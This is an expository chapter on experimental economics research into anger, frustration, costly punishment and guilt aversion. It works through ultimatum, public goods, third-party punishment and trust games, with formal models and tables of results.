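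The ultimatum minigame limits the proposer to two offers. The default takes effect automatically, while the responder can accept or reject the greedy offer. For example, the default might give each player $5, and the greedy offer might give the proposer $9 and the responder $1. Rejecting the greedy offer leaves both with nothing.

A responder who thinks the default is 80% likely and plans to accept a greedy offer expects 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2 dollars. When the greedy offer arrives, the most she can still get is $1, so her frustration is 3.2. Accepting is worth 1 − *k* × 3.2 × 9, or 1 − 28.8*k*, and rejecting is worth 0. She rejects if *k* is above 1/28.8, or about 0.035.

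A second responder has the same plan but thinks the default is only 20% likely. She expects $1.80, so the same offer frustrates her by only 0.8, and she rejects it only if *k* is above 1/7.2, or about 0.14. She would have to be four times as sensitive to anger as the first responder to reject it. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, both women reject if their dislike of being behind, alpha, is above 1/8, regardless of what they expected.

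The responder's own plan matters too. If the second responder plans to reject greedy offers, she expects only $1 from the game, so an offer of $1 doesn't frustrate her and she takes it. If she plans to accept and *k* is above 1/7.2, the offer frustrates her and she rejects it. Either way she fails to do what she planned. The theory requires plans and choices to agree, so she has to be undecided, accepting with probability 1/(7.2*k*). When her sensitivity *k* is twice the threshold, she accepts half the time. The first responder's plan matters much less, since planning to reject moves her threshold only from 1/28.8 to 1/27.

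A responder who is certain of a greedy offer is not frustrated by it, and accepts it no matter how prone to anger she is. A responder who is certain of the default has a frustration of 4 if she gets the greedy offer, and rejects it if *k* is above 1/36. A proposer who knows this chooses the default, so the responder never has to carry out her threat to reject. This is a mathematical version of Frank's argument that a temper can benefit the person who has it. Battigalli and colleagues prove that in two-player games where one player moves and the other responds, an anger-prone second player earns at least as much in equilibrium as a selfish one would. They assume that the first player knows how anger-prone the second is.

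The theory can't explain refusals in the impunity game any better than inequity aversion can. The proposer in that game keeps the $9 whatever the responder does, so the anger term is the same for both options and accepting is always better by $1. The theory also can't explain why people repay trust, since this kind of anger never makes anyone want another player to have more. Economists use guilt, another belief-dependent preference, to explain that.

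### Frustration with nobody to blame

Battigalli and colleagues give three versions of the theory, which differ in whom a frustrated person gets angry at. With simple anger, they get angry at any other player. With anger from blaming behaviour, they get angry only at a player who could have left them better off by acting differently. With anger from blaming intentions, they also consider what the other player meant to do, so a proposer who probably intended the fair offer gets some credit for it. The first two versions make the same predictions in the ultimatum minigame, because the proposer is the only person to blame.

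Simple anger differs from the other two versions in an example about a handyman who hits his thumb with a hammer and can take it out on his apprentice, at some cost to himself. He may do so under simple anger, but not under the other two, because the apprentice did nothing to cause the injury.

Persson (2018), in *Testing the impact of frustration and anger when responsibility is low*, ran an experiment in which the potential victim had little or no responsibility for the loss. People who got less money than they expected felt worse, but their feelings did not affect their behavior. This is good evidence against simple anger. It also fits appraisal theory, on which a person can be upset about a loss without being angry at anyone.

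Researchers disagree about how much else the result rules out. Battigalli and colleagues think it favours either version of the theory that includes blame. Battigalli, Chiara Aina and Astrid Gamba later interpreted it as evidence against one form of blaming behaviour as well. Some evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that people get angry at others who are not responsible. Card and Dahl found in 2011 that police in the United States receive more reports of husbands assaulting their wives when the local football team loses a game it was favoured to win.

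### Raising the stakes of disappointment

*Frustration and anger in the Ultimatum Game*, by Aina, Battigalli and Gamba (2020), tests the theory in a setting where there is someone to blame. At Bocconi University in Milan, 352 students played the minigame once, in anonymous pairs. In the baseline version, the default gave each player €8. In the other version, it gave the proposer €8 and the responder €11. The greedy offer was the same in both, so an inequity-averse responder should reject it equally often. A responder prone to anger should reject it more often when the default would have given her €11, provided she thinks the default is at least as likely as in the baseline.

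The researchers also varied how responders answered. Under direct response, a responder saw the proposer's move and then chose. Under the strategy method, she said in advance what she would do if the offer was greedy. Her answer counts only if the proposer makes the greedy offer, so someone who cares only about the payoffs, or who wants to return unkindness, should answer the same way under both methods. But the theory of anger predicts fewer rejections under the strategy method, because nothing has disappointed the responder yet.

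Before playing, each responder guessed how many of the other ten proposers in the session would choose the default. A correct guess was worth €10 and a wrong one €2. The experimenters paid each pair either for their guesses or for the game.

| Method | Responder's default payoff | Responders who decided | Rejected the greedy offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct response | €8 | 35 | 49% |
| Direct response | €11 | 37 | 43% |
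| Strategy method | €8 | 33 | 27% |
| Strategy method | €11 | 33 | 21% |

Responders rejected about 46% of greedy offers under direct response and 24% under the strategy method. This difference is significant (*p* = 0.008) and hard to explain with a theory based only on payoffs or intentions.

Other experiments have given mixed results, though. Aina and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found more rejections under the strategy method, not fewer. In the experiments it covered, responders named the lowest offer they would accept, and Aina and colleagues suggest that this question makes people think about principles or imagine that the proposer can see their answer. This is plausible, but they describe it as speculation. If people can't be frustrated by an offer they haven't received, as the theory holds, frustration can't explain Blount's results either, because her responders also named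 their minimum offers in advance.

The larger default payoff did not increase rejections as predicted. Rejections were slightly less common when responders could have had €11, and the difference was not significant under either method. Under direct response, responders in both versions put the chance of the default at 54% on average, so the extra €3 should have raised their expected payoff by about €1.60 and made the greedy offer more frustrating. But the test was small, and the margin of error doesn't rule out an increase in rejections of as much as 18 percentage points.

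An earlier experiment shows why it was important to measure expectations. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher compared responses to an 8–2 offer when the proposer's alternative was 5–5 and when it was 2–8, in the responder's favour. Aina and colleagues report that responders rejected 44% of these offers in the first case and 27% in the second, even though they had missed out on more in the second. But proposers also chose 8–2 more often in the second case, 73% of the time compared with 31%. A responder who foresaw this and planned to accept would have expected about 3.6 instead of 4.1, and so would have been less frustrated. The theory can therefore explain the drop in rejections, but it can't explain the Milan result in the same way because expectations there stayed level.

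Aina and colleagues suggest that moral outrage cancelled out the effect. A greedy offer violates an obvious standard of fairness when the default is an equal split, but it may seem more excusable when the default gives the responder more than the proposer. They found that men rejected somewhat more often with the higher default and women somewhat less, and they suggest that women are more sensitive to moral outrage. They warn that they did not design the experiment to compare the sexes, and most of the students were men.

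Anger can deter greedy offers only if proposers expect it, and many of these proposers don't seem to have expected it. Nearly two thirds of them made the greedy offer, and neither the method nor the default payoff made a significant difference. Under direct response, they thought 70% to 73% of responders would accept, but only 51% to 57% did.

### Do expectations cause rejections?

The strongest support for the theory comes from responders' expectations. Under direct response, responders who rejected the greedy offer had thought the default 62% likely on average, compared with 42% for those who accepted. Reciprocity doesn't predict this difference, because it depends on what the proposer intended, not on what the responder expected to receive.

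However, expectations also mattered under the strategy method, where the theory gives them no role. A responder who thought the default ten percentage points more likely was about 9 points less likely to accept under direct response and about 6 points less likely under the strategy method. The difference between these effects was not significant (*p* = 0.12). Expectations may partly have reflected views about fairness. People who think a fair split is the only decent choice may both expect it from others and refuse anything less, even if disappointment plays no part. Aina and colleagues can't exclude this because they measured expectations without changing them. They did change the default payoff, but this had no detectable effect.

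*Expectations in the Ultimatum Game* is stronger evidence of a causal effect because the researchers manipulated expectations. Sixty-two participants each played 180 rounds as responder for pots of €20. They were supposedly dealing with four groups of proposers, and a chart showed them the offers each group had made before. The offers in each chart had a high or low average and a wide or narrow spread. Participants accepted more offers when the chart led them to expect low ones. Half of them changed their behaviour systematically with the charts, 39% were indistinguishable from people with inequity aversion, and 11% accepted everything. The test for counting someone as responsive to the charts was strict, so some of the 39% may have responded to expectations too.

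This fits the theory of frustration well, but a chart of past offers also shows participants what is normal, so those who saw low offers may have changed their minds about what was fair. Participants were also more willing to accept low offers when the spread of past offers was wide, especially if the average was high. The theory doesn't readily explain this, because frustration depends on the payoff a person expects, and the spread hardly changes that. The finding would make sense if people treat a low offer as less of a violation of the norm when offers vary a lot.

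Experiments on the power-to-take game try to separate disappointment from unfairness as causes of anger. One player decides what share of another's money to take, and the second player can destroy some or all of the money before it changes hands. Battigalli and colleagues report that anger in this game depended on how far the share taken exceeded what the victim had expected, while how far it exceeded what the victim called fair made no significant difference. The victims reported both their expectations and their views of fairness, so this is a correlation, but the ultimatum experiments need this comparison.

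### A rational choice account, an emotion account or both

Zizzo (2003), in *Anger, Rationality and Neuroeconomics*, calls a choice rational if it maximises a stable and reasonably simple utility function. Simplicity matters because a sufficiently complicated function could justify any choice. Choices made in anger can meet this definition because the rule for when a person gets angry can stay the same even though her anger comes and goes.

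He also describes three ways anger could fail to fit. Intense anger might make people worse at thinking. People might underestimate how much anger will change their behavior, so that someone who would never plan to punch another driver does it in a rage. And it may be impossible to give a simple list of the circumstances in which a person feels wronged.

Battigalli and colleagues' theory fits both of the accounts compared so far. The responder maximises her utility, but she would take the $1 if her frustration were zero, so in the theory a feeling causes the rejection. Zizzo's first two problems don't arise, because the theory's players reason perfectly well when angry and foresee how they will react. The third problem remains. The theory uses a simple rule, that people get angry when they can no longer get the money they expected, and the Milan experiment suggests that this rule is incomplete.

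It is less clear that the theory is about a feeling. *F* is the difference between two sums of money. Battigalli and colleagues leave out how unpleasant anger is and model only the urge to retaliate, so someone who felt nothing but retaliated when her payoff fell short of her expectations would make the same choices. Aina and colleagues measured how angry responders were, but only after the payoffs, so they did not use the answers to explain the rejections. *Anger and Gender*, an online experiment with 597 Italian participants that applies the same theory, measured emotions straight after participants learned whether their partner in a trust game had defected. Defection made participants feel much worse, and anger was the strongest reaction. This supports the claim that defection causes anger, but the claim that anger causes punishment needs separate evidence.

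The comparison of direct response with the strategy method is more informative about emotion than the other Milan results. An unemotional responder could work out in advance how far a greedy offer would fall short of her expectations, and would have no reason to answer differently once it arrived. If larger experiments found no gap between the two methods, there would be little reason to call the theory's variable anger. The whole theory would be in doubt if experimenters assigned expectations at random, kept payoffs and ideas of fairness fixed, and found that rejections stayed the same.

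Defenders of the theory could still adjust it, but that would make it harder to test. Aina and colleagues consider letting responders feel some frustration at an offer they only imagine, which would explain why expectations mattered under the strategy method. The theory would then predict that expectations matter less there, rather than not at all, and the Milan experiment was too small to show that they matter less.

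## Paying to punish free riders and unfair strangers

A responder who rejects a low offer punishes the person who wronged her. In a group, one member's free riding hurts everybody a little, and anyone who pays to punish the free rider bears the whole cost while the others share the benefit. A selfish member would therefore leave the punishing to somebody else.

### Punishment in the public goods game

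Fehr and Gächter added a punishment stage to the four-player public goods game described earlier. After seeing one another's contributions, players could assign up to ten points to any other member of the group. Each point took away 10% of the recipient's earnings from the contribution stage. One point cost the punisher 1 token and two cost 2, but the price per point then rose, so that ten points cost 30. The instructions called them "points" and did not mention punishment.

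The 112 students in Zurich played ten periods with punishment and ten without. Some stayed in the same group throughout, while others changed groups at random every period, in sessions of 24, so they had less than a 0.05% chance of meeting the same three people in the next period. Even in the fixed groups, players couldn't track one another, because the computer listed the other contributions in random order, and nobody learned who had punished them.

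A selfish player never punishes in this game, because punishment points cost tokens and, in the changing groups, any improvement in the free rider's behaviour benefits somebody else. Selfish players who expect no punishment have no reason to contribute, so contributions should be zero with or without the punishment stage. Backward induction from the known last round gives the same prediction for the fixed groups.

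When players could punish, average contributions in the changing groups were 58% of the tokens, two to four times as high as when they couldn't. Fehr and Gächter also report that, with punishment, 82.5% of players in the fixed groups contributed all their tokens in the final period. Without punishment, between 53% and 75% contributed nothing in that period.

A little punishment can make free riding unprofitable. Without punishment, a lone free rider among three full contributors ends with 44 tokens. If each of the others spends one token to assign him one punishment point, he loses 13.2 tokens and ends with 30.8, less than the 32 he would have had by contributing.

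Fehr and Gächter published another experiment in 2002, in which players never met the same person again and each unit a player spent on punishment took three from the person punished. According to Macmillan's *Altruistic punishment increases cooperation*, a textbook summary of the data, cooperation rose from trial to trial when players could punish and fell when they couldn't. Fehr and Gächter called this punishment "altruistic" because the punisher pays for it, while the people who later play with the free rider benefit from his improved behavior. The term describes only these consequences, whatever the punisher's motive.

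They attributed the punishment to anger. In questionnaires, cooperators reported strong negative emotions towards free riders. Both the emotions and the punishment were stronger the further a free rider had fallen below the group's standard. But a calm dislike of unfairness could produce the same pattern of punishment, so the questionnaires can't show that anger caused it.

### Reputation, inequality and the price of punishing

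Reputation is the easiest explanation to test. A player might punish a partner to make him cooperate later, but that reason doesn't apply in a last round or with someone she'll never meet again. Fehr and Gächter ran sessions in which nobody could meet twice, and neither contributions nor punishment differed significantly from those in the randomly changing groups. Players may still have brought habits from everyday life into the laboratory, but they weren't punishing people to secure their future cooperation.

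Inequity aversion does better. In a group, Fehr and Schmidt's formula adds up the gaps between a player and everyone ahead of her, multiplies the total by alpha and divides by the number of other players. It does the same for the players behind her, using beta.

The three contributors above have 24 tokens each, and the free rider has 44. If one contributor buys a single point, she has 23 tokens and he has 39.6. Her gap to him shrinks by 3.4 tokens, but she falls 1 token behind each of the other contributors, so the total of her gaps shrinks by only 1.4. Buying the point is worth it to her only if α × 1.4/3 is at least 1, which requires an α above 2.1. If the other two contributors are each buying a point anyway, she doesn't fall behind them by buying one too, and an α of about 0.9 is enough. Inequity aversion can therefore explain the punishment, though people with a moderate dislike of being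 behind will punish only if they expect others to punish too.

Someone with a taste for reciprocity wants to harm a person who has behaved unkindly, whether or not this narrows the gap in earnings. Reciprocity and inequity aversion make different predictions when each token spent on punishment destroys only one token. The gap between punisher and free rider then stays the same, so an inequity-averse player has no reason to punish at any alpha. In experiments with this price, cooperators still paid to punish defectors. This counts against inequity aversion as a full explanation, but it fits anger and reciprocity equally well.

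People punish less when punishing costs more. *The Role of Emotions in Public Goods Games with and without Punishment* (Noussair, Tucker and colleagues, 2023) cites two studies that found this and compares the pattern to ordinary consumer demand. A rational choice account that includes a taste for punishment predicts it. The pattern would count against an emotion-based account only if that account claimed that angry people ignore costs, and results from the impunity game already give good reason to reject that claim. Whether people punish less at higher prices is therefore a poor test of the emotion-based account.

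### Envy or anger in an onlooker

Onlookers allow a better test because they have lost nothing themselves. In third-party punishment games, one person divides money with another who has no say, and an onlooker can pay to reduce the divider's earnings. In most of these experiments, the onlooker starts with less money than a selfish divider ends up with, so she may be punishing him for treating the other person badly or because she envies his larger payoff. Many of the experiments also use the strategy method, in which onlookers decide in advance how they would respond to each possible division, and people may misjudge how angry they would be if they actually saw the selfish act.

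One pair of experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, tested both possibilities. The larger one had 323 onlookers. The divider had 50 cents and could give a stranger either 25 cents or nothing. The onlooker had either 25 or 50 cents and could spend up to 10 cents on punishment. Each cent spent took three cents from the divider. Some onlookers learned the divider's choice before responding, while others said in advance how they would respond to each choice.

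Fehr and Schmidt's formula predicts that an onlooker with 25 cents will punish a selfish divider with 50 cents if her alpha is large enough, because each cent she spends narrows the gap between them by 2 cents. An onlooker with 50 cents, the same as him, should never punish him, because doing so would cost her money and put her ahead of him, which she also dislikes.

| Onlooker's money | Answered after seeing the selfish choice | Answered in advance |
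|---|---|---|
| 25 cents | 2.33 cents | 2.32 cents |
| 50 cents | 1.63 cents | 1.94 cents |

The table shows how much onlookers spent on average to punish a selfish divider. They spent only 0.21 cents to punish a fair one. Onlookers with 25 cents reported more envy than those with 50, but they didn't punish significantly more. In the other experiment, which had 153 onlookers, those who started with less than the divider punished slightly less than those who started with the same amount, but again not significantly. Doubling everyone's money made no difference, so having less to spend was probably not why the poorer onlookers punished less.

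These results count against both envy and the formula as explanations, since onlookers who had as much money as the divider still punished him. People may also dislike inequality between two strangers, as some economists suppose, but the formula doesn't include that preference.

The results also fit poorly with the formal theory of anger, which predicts that the onlooker won't punish because she still has all the money she expected and so has no frustration. The method of answering made no difference either, whereas responders in Milan rejected about twice as often when they faced an actual greedy offer. An onlooker's anger, if that's what it is, seems to come from seeing someone break a rule.

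Angrier onlookers punished more in both experiments, but more envious onlookers did not. The onlookers rated their feelings only after choosing how much to punish, so punishing may have made them angry, or they may have reported anger because it seemed a respectable reason to punish. The experimenters pointed out both problems and recommended making people angry before they choose.

### Anger from elsewhere and anger at the act

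The preprint *Investigating the Causal Effects of Anger on Costly Third-Party Punishment* reports eight experiments, with 3,328 participants in total, in which participants watched a dictator treat a recipient unfairly and could pay to punish the dictator. The experiments differed in the source of the participants' anger.

In five of them, the anger was incidental. The researchers provoked it with imagery or by having participants recall events from their own lives, without changing anything in the game. The participants became angrier but did not punish more than a neutral control group.

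Small samples are unlikely to explain these null results. The eight experiments averaged 416 participants each. Split into two equal groups, that many participants give about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.27 standard deviations. Earlier experiments had reported that anger affected adults' punishment by between 0.75 and 1.20 standard deviations, and five experiments of roughly this size would be very unlikely to all miss an effect that large.

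In the other three, the anger was integral. Two of these compared a dictator who took a lot from the recipient with one who gave little, each leaving the recipient with the same unfair share. Participants were angrier at the taker and punished him more. In the third, every participant faced a dictator who had taken an unfair share, but the researchers told some participants to intensify their emotional reactions and others to take a neutral stance. The first group reported more anger and punished more. In all three, the researchers used statistical analysis to attribute the extra punishment to anger, though such an analysis can mislead if something unmeasured affects both anger and punishment.

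Comparing taking with giving rules out any explanation based only on final payoffs. It doesn't rule out reciprocity or respect for norms, because taking money seems worse than failing to give it, and a calm person who punishes according to how badly someone behaved would also punish the taker more.

Telling people to intensify their emotions or stay neutral is a much better test of emotion, because the dictator's act, the payoffs and the description of the game were the same for both groups. A fixed preference over payoffs and intentions would not lead the two groups to punish differently. The difference in their punishment is the best evidence in the public goods and third-party experiments that anger contributes to punishment.

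The experiment is still open to objections. A person trying to feel more strongly may dwell on how unfair the dictator was, so that the instruction changes her judgement as well as her anger. She may also guess that the researchers expect an upset person to punish. And because the experiment compared intensifying emotion with staying neutral, it's hard to know whether the first instruction raised punishment above its usual level or the second lowered it.

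The five null results narrow the emotion-based account but don't refute it. If angry people want to hurt only the person they are angry at, remembering something that angered them last year shouldn't make them punish a dictator who wasn't to blame for it. Persson's experiment is consistent with this, since people disappointed by a loss did not take it out on someone who wasn't responsible. The null results are equally compatible with rational choice, because on that account an irrelevant memory shouldn't affect the decision at all.

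### Experiments in which old anger did matter

Other researchers have found that incidental anger does increase punishment. In *Anger motivates costly punishment of unfair behavior* (2014), participants punished more after a task unrelated to the game had made them angry. Nelissen and Zeelenberg (2009) manipulated anger and guilt separately and found that each independently affected third-party punishment.

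The most detailed evidence comes from *Costly Third-Party Interventions* (2016), by Gummerum, Van Dillen and colleagues in England and the Netherlands. Adults wrote for three minutes about either an event that had made them furious or their dinner the night before, then spent three minutes either looking at a blank screen or playing Tetris. As third parties, they had 5 points each and could spend a point to take 2 from someone who had divided 10 points with another person.

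After the blank screen, the angry participants punished more than the neutral ones, especially when the division was very unequal. After Tetris there was no difference in punishment, and the angry participants no longer reported significantly more anger. The researchers concluded that anger carries over only if people keep attending to it. This resembles the argument that waiting reduces rejections in the ultimatum game because anger fades, but here the anger lasted through three minutes of waiting and only distraction removed it.

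The statistics overstate the amount of evidence. The analysis covered 137 people who each made eleven decisions. Its tests have about 1,500 degrees of freedom, close to the total number of decisions, even though eleven decisions from one person provide less evidence than eleven from different people.

*Ire and Punishment* (Gummerum, López-Pérez and colleagues, 2022) used the same writing task with 8-year-olds, 13-year-olds and adults. One experiment was an ultimatum game with 210 participants. At every age, angry participants rejected unequal offers more often than neutral participants did, but not equal offers. The fitted model implies that a typical adult offered 3 points out of 10 would reject the offer about 20% of the time in the neutral condition and about 79% in the angry one. For a typical 8-year-old, the figures are about 34% and 67%.

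The other experiment, with 208 participants, was a third-party punishment game. Anger did not significantly affect the children's punishment. Angry adolescents spent more on punishing than neutral ones whether or not the division was equal, while angry adults punished more only when it was unequal. By the model's estimates, a typical adult who saw someone give away 3 points out of 10 would punish about 60% of the time in the neutral condition and 85% in the angry condition.

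Gummerum and colleagues explain the age difference through appraisal. They argue that even young children get angry when someone blocks their own goals, but that anger at a broken norm that harms someone else develops later. They may be right, but they had to delete what participants wrote about their memories of being furious, so they couldn't compare what made people of different ages angry.

The results for adult onlookers contradict the preprint's five null results, even though some of the preprint's experiments used a similar method, asking people to recall events from their own lives. The preprint's evidence deserves more weight because the 2022 experiment had only 34 adults in each condition, and small samples tend to exaggerate the effects researchers find. Participants who have just described something infuriating and then see an unfair division may also guess what the experiment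 is about.

The ultimatum result is a different matter. The preprint tested only onlookers, so incidental anger may well affect people who are themselves the victims.

Evidence from the public goods game is also mixed. In Drouvelis and Grosskopf's *The Effects of Induced Emotions on Pro-Social Behaviour* (2015), angry participants punished more than happy ones in a game played once. Their newer paper, *The effects of induced emotions on punishment and reward* (2026), reports that induced mood affected neither how much people punished overall nor how likely they were to punish. Among those who did punish, people in a negative mood punished more harshly than people in a positive one. This last comparison is weaker because it leaves out everyone who chose not to punish, so the remaining groups may differ in more than their mood. Neither paper's comparison can show whether the bad mood increased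 punishment or the good mood reduced it.

Anger doesn't seem to make people want to help the victim, either. In another experiment in the 2016 paper, onlookers could pay to compensate the victim but not to punish the divider, and those who had recalled an event that made them furious compensated less than the neutral group. People who recalled an injustice to someone they cared for compensated more than those who recalled an injustice to themselves. *Altruistic punishment is connected to trait anger, not trait altruism* reports that when compensation is available, the people who punish tend to have angry temperaments, not altruistic ones. Anger explains this better than a general preference for fair outcomes does, because compensation would serve that preference just as well.

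### Retaliation, guilt and shame

Punishment can sustain cooperation only if the punished person changes their behaviour instead of retaliating. Hopfensitz and Reuben (2005), in *The Importance of Emotions for the Effectiveness of Social Punishment*, studied this with a two-player game. The first mover starts with 150 points and the second mover with 100. If the first mover cooperates, they transfer 50 points, which become 300 for the second mover. The second mover can then return 150, 50 or no points.

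The first mover can then punish the second mover, who loses four points for each point the first mover spends. The second mover can retaliate at the same rate, and the two can keep punishing each other in turn until one stops or runs out of points. Players rated their feelings on a seven-point scale after seeing what the other had done and before responding. Of the 162 students, 136 played this version, and the rest played without punishment. Everyone played twice, with different partners.

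When second movers returned less than 150 points, first movers punished 68% of the time, though selfish players would never punish or retaliate. About 61% of angry first movers punished, compared with 6% of those who weren't angry. For the same amount returned, first movers were angrier when they had expected more back, as the formal theory of anger predicts.

Second movers who had been selfish and then been punished still got angry. They had 20 opportunities to retaliate and took 8. In 13 of the 20 cases they had at least as many points as the first mover, and they retaliated in 7 of those 13. Inequity aversion can't explain those 7, because retaliating cost them points and made the outcome more unequal.

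Anger alone did not predict retaliation well. Guilt did much better, and the combination was striking.

| Second mover's feelings after punishment | Share who retaliated |
|---|---|
| Guilty | 15% |
| Not guilty | 65% |
| Angry and guilty | 0% |
| Angry and not guilty | 100% |

Hopfensitz and Reuben conclude that guilt restrains the urge to retaliate that anger creates. Shame gave very similar results, and a statistical analysis of all the ratings grouped it with guilt, so the experiment can't separate the two. Guilty players also returned 50 points more in the next game than in the first, while those who felt no guilt returned 9 points less, but this difference was not significant (*p* = 0.11).

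The sample is tiny, so 0% and 100% shouldn't be taken literally. The researchers also measured guilt without manipulating it, so a concern for fairness might lead second movers both to feel guilty and to refuse to retaliate, without the guilt affecting their decision. Being punished didn't make people feel guiltier, which suggests that punishment works on people who already think they behaved badly and only angers those who don't.

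Guilt may also have affected choices before anyone punished. Second movers who thought it unfair to return little sent back an average of 117.5 points, while the others sent back 59.4. Hopfensitz and Reuben suggest that fair-minded players return more to avoid feeling guilty. This fits easily with a rational choice account, but it is harder to explain why angry people spend points on retaliation, unless the account assumes they have a taste for revenge.

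Retaliation raised the cost of punishment for first movers from 0.25 points to about 0.40 for each point they removed. Other researchers have found that punishment stops sustaining cooperation in public goods games once this cost exceeds 0.50. In this experiment, the threat of punishment made second movers return more, an average of about 97 to 109 points when the first mover could punish and about 36 to 42 when the first mover couldn't. But the players destroyed so many points that average earnings in the first game were 189 with punishment and 231 without, although this difference wasn't significant.

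### Disapproval without a fine

People also respond to punishment that costs them nothing. Noussair and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which players could assign one another points that only expressed disapproval. The points cost neither side anything, so a selfish player should ignore them, yet players used them against free riders and contributions rose.

A rational choice theorist can explain why disapproval works by supposing that people prefer to avoid it. On an emotion-based account, it works because it hurts. To see which emotions accompany each kind of punishment, Noussair and colleagues filmed players' faces during ten periods of a four-player public goods game and used software to estimate their emotions from their expressions. One version of the game had no punishment, one had disapproval points, and one had fines, where a player could spend one token to remove three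 from another player.

When players could only express disapproval, those who cooperated, punished free riders or raised their contributions tended to show more positive emotion. Players who received disapproval showed more negative emotion. With fines, the links between emotion and behaviour were less consistent. Noussair and colleagues conclude that fines rely less on emotion and seem to work simply by making free riding less profitable.

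This is plausible, since a fine of 13 tokens gives even an unfeeling free rider a reason to contribute. But the software recognised only six basic emotions: happiness, anger, fear, disgust, sadness and surprise. Guilt and shame, which mattered most to punished players in Hopfensitz and Reuben's experiment, have no facial expression that an observer can readily identify, so the study could have missed the feelings that make fines work without retaliation. The evidence is also correlational, as Noussair and colleagues acknowledge.

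If people punish partly to express anger, they should impose smaller fines when they can express it in another way. Noussair and colleagues report that Dickinson and Masclet tested this in a public goods game by making players wait five minutes before punishing. Some could also rate their feelings and write messages to their group that they knew nobody would receive. The more ways players had to express their emotions, the less they spent on punishment. Xiao and Houser found that people reject fewer ultimatum offers when they can send an angry note. Dickinson and Masclet's result suggests that the note reduces rejections because it lets people vent, rather than because it is itself a punishment.

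In contrast, *Communicating emotions, but not expressing them privately, reduces moral punishment*, a study of the prisoner's dilemma, reports that players punished less when they could tell the other player how they felt, but not when they could only express it privately. If this result is right, angry people want the offender to know they are angry, and a message can partly replace a fine. Someone with a calm preference for teaching free riders a lesson would also want to get that message across.

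## Keeping promises in the trust game

Messages can also change behaviour before anyone has done wrong. If the second player in a trust game can promise to share the money, more first players take the risk and more second players repay them. Selfish players would ignore such a promise, since nobody can enforce it. Economists attribute the effect to guilt, which they have included in a utility function much as they did anger.

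### What the messages did

In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) had 230 pairs of people at the University of California, Santa Barbara, each play a trust game once. If the first player stays out, both get $5. If he goes in, the second player can either take $14 and leave him nothing, or roll a die. If she rolls, she gets $10, and he gets $12 unless the die shows a one, in which case he gets nothing. His average payoff from a roll is $10. A first player who ends up with nothing can't tell whether his partner chose not to roll or rolled a one.

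Second players chose before they knew whether the first player had gone in. In some sessions the second player could send the first player any message beforehand, and in others the first player could send one to the second. Charness and Dufwenberg also ran sessions that paid both players $7 if the first player stayed out, which made trust less attractive.

| Payoff for staying out | Who could write | First player went in | Second player chose to repay | Both |
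|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | nobody | 56% | 44% | 20% |
| $5 | second player | 74% | 67% | 50% |
| $5 | first player | 67% | 39% | 26% |
| $7 | nobody | 23% | 25% | 8% |
| $7 | second player | 47% | 49% | 31% |

Messages from the second player raised both trust and repayment, while messages from the first player made no clear difference. Promises account for much of the increase. Of the 91 second players who could write, 48 said in some form that they would roll, and 79% of those 48 rolled, compared with 33% of the rest. Worry about the experimenter's opinion doesn't seem to explain these results. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports a double-blind version of the experiment, with results statistically indistinguishable from the originals.

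### Guilt as a formula

Charness and Dufwenberg explain their results by guilt aversion. A guilt-averse player loses utility in proportion to how far her action leaves the other player's payoff below what she thinks he expected. Let τ (tau) be the probability of repayment she thinks he expected, and let γ (gamma) be her sensitivity to guilt. Repayment is worth $10 to him on average, so she thinks he expected 10τ dollars. If she keeps everything, he falls short by that amount.

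*u*(keep) = 14 − γ · 10τ

*u*(repay) = 10

She repays if 14 − 10γτ is less than 10, that is, if γτ exceeds 0.4. A γ of 1 means that letting him down by a dollar bothers her as much as losing a dollar, so she repays if she thinks he put the chance of repayment above 40%. With a γ of 0.5, she repays only if she thinks he put it above 80%. If γ is below 0.4, she never repays, because letting down even a partner who felt certain of the money would bother her less than giving up the extra $4.

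A promise works by raising τ. To measure τ, Charness and Dufwenberg asked second players, after they had chosen, to guess the average chance of repayment that first players who went in had expected. A guess within five percentage points earned $5. In the $5 version of the game, the average guess was 46% without messages and 64% when second players could write. If everyone had held the average belief, the γ needed for repayment would have fallen from 0.87 to 0.63. The rise in repayment from 44% to 67% would then mean that a little over a fifth of players had a sensitivity between those two values, which is possible but a lot for such a narrow range.

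As with the notes in the ultimatum game, inequity aversion can't explain the effect. Reciprocity predicts the opposite effect, because a first player who believes the promise expects to gain by going in, which makes going in less generous and gives his partner less reason to be kind in return.

In all five versions, second players who repaid gave higher guesses than those who didn't (54% against 40% in the $5 version without messages). But two results fit the formula badly. Second players who promised guessed 63% on average and those who didn't guessed 55%, a much smaller gap than the one between their repayment rates (79% and 33%). This may be partly because the question was about first players in general, while a promise mainly affects the one who receives it. Repayment was also lower when staying out paid $7, though the choice between keeping and repaying was identical and the guesses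 without messages were nearly the same. Reciprocity could explain this, because a first player who goes in does his partner less of a favour if she would have had $7 anyway. Without messages, however, the difference in repayment was only marginally significant (*p* = 0.089).

### Do people repay because others expect it?

The link between guesses and repayment may have a simpler explanation. People tend to assume that others think as they do, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. Once a second player decides to repay, for whatever reason, she may assume that most people would do the same, and so guess that first players expect it.

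To rule this out, Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2010), in *Testing guilt aversion*, told second players what their partners expected. They had asked each first player to guess the outcome and paid for accuracy, without mentioning that the partner would see the guess, so first players had no reason to exaggerate. A guilt-averse second player should give more to a partner who guessed higher.

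Three games in Sweden and Norway, with 455 participants in total, tested whether people give more when they see that the other player expects more. In a dictator game, the correlation between the recipient's guess and the gift was −0.08. The corresponding correlation was 0.09 in a trust game where the first player's money grew fivefold, and −0.07 in a near copy of Charness and Dufwenberg's game. None was significantly different from zero. In the copy, second players who repaid had seen an average guess of 42%, and those who kept the money had seen 46%.

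These results give little support for guilt aversion, but the samples were modest. The larger trust game had 88 usable pairs, so the true correlation could be as high as about 0.29. Other experimenters have found that dictators give more as expectations rise, then less once the expectations seem unreasonable, and that pattern could produce a correlation near zero. It doesn't seem to explain the result of the Swedish dictator game, where the correlation was still about −0.01 after Ellingsen and colleagues left out everyone who had hoped for more than half.

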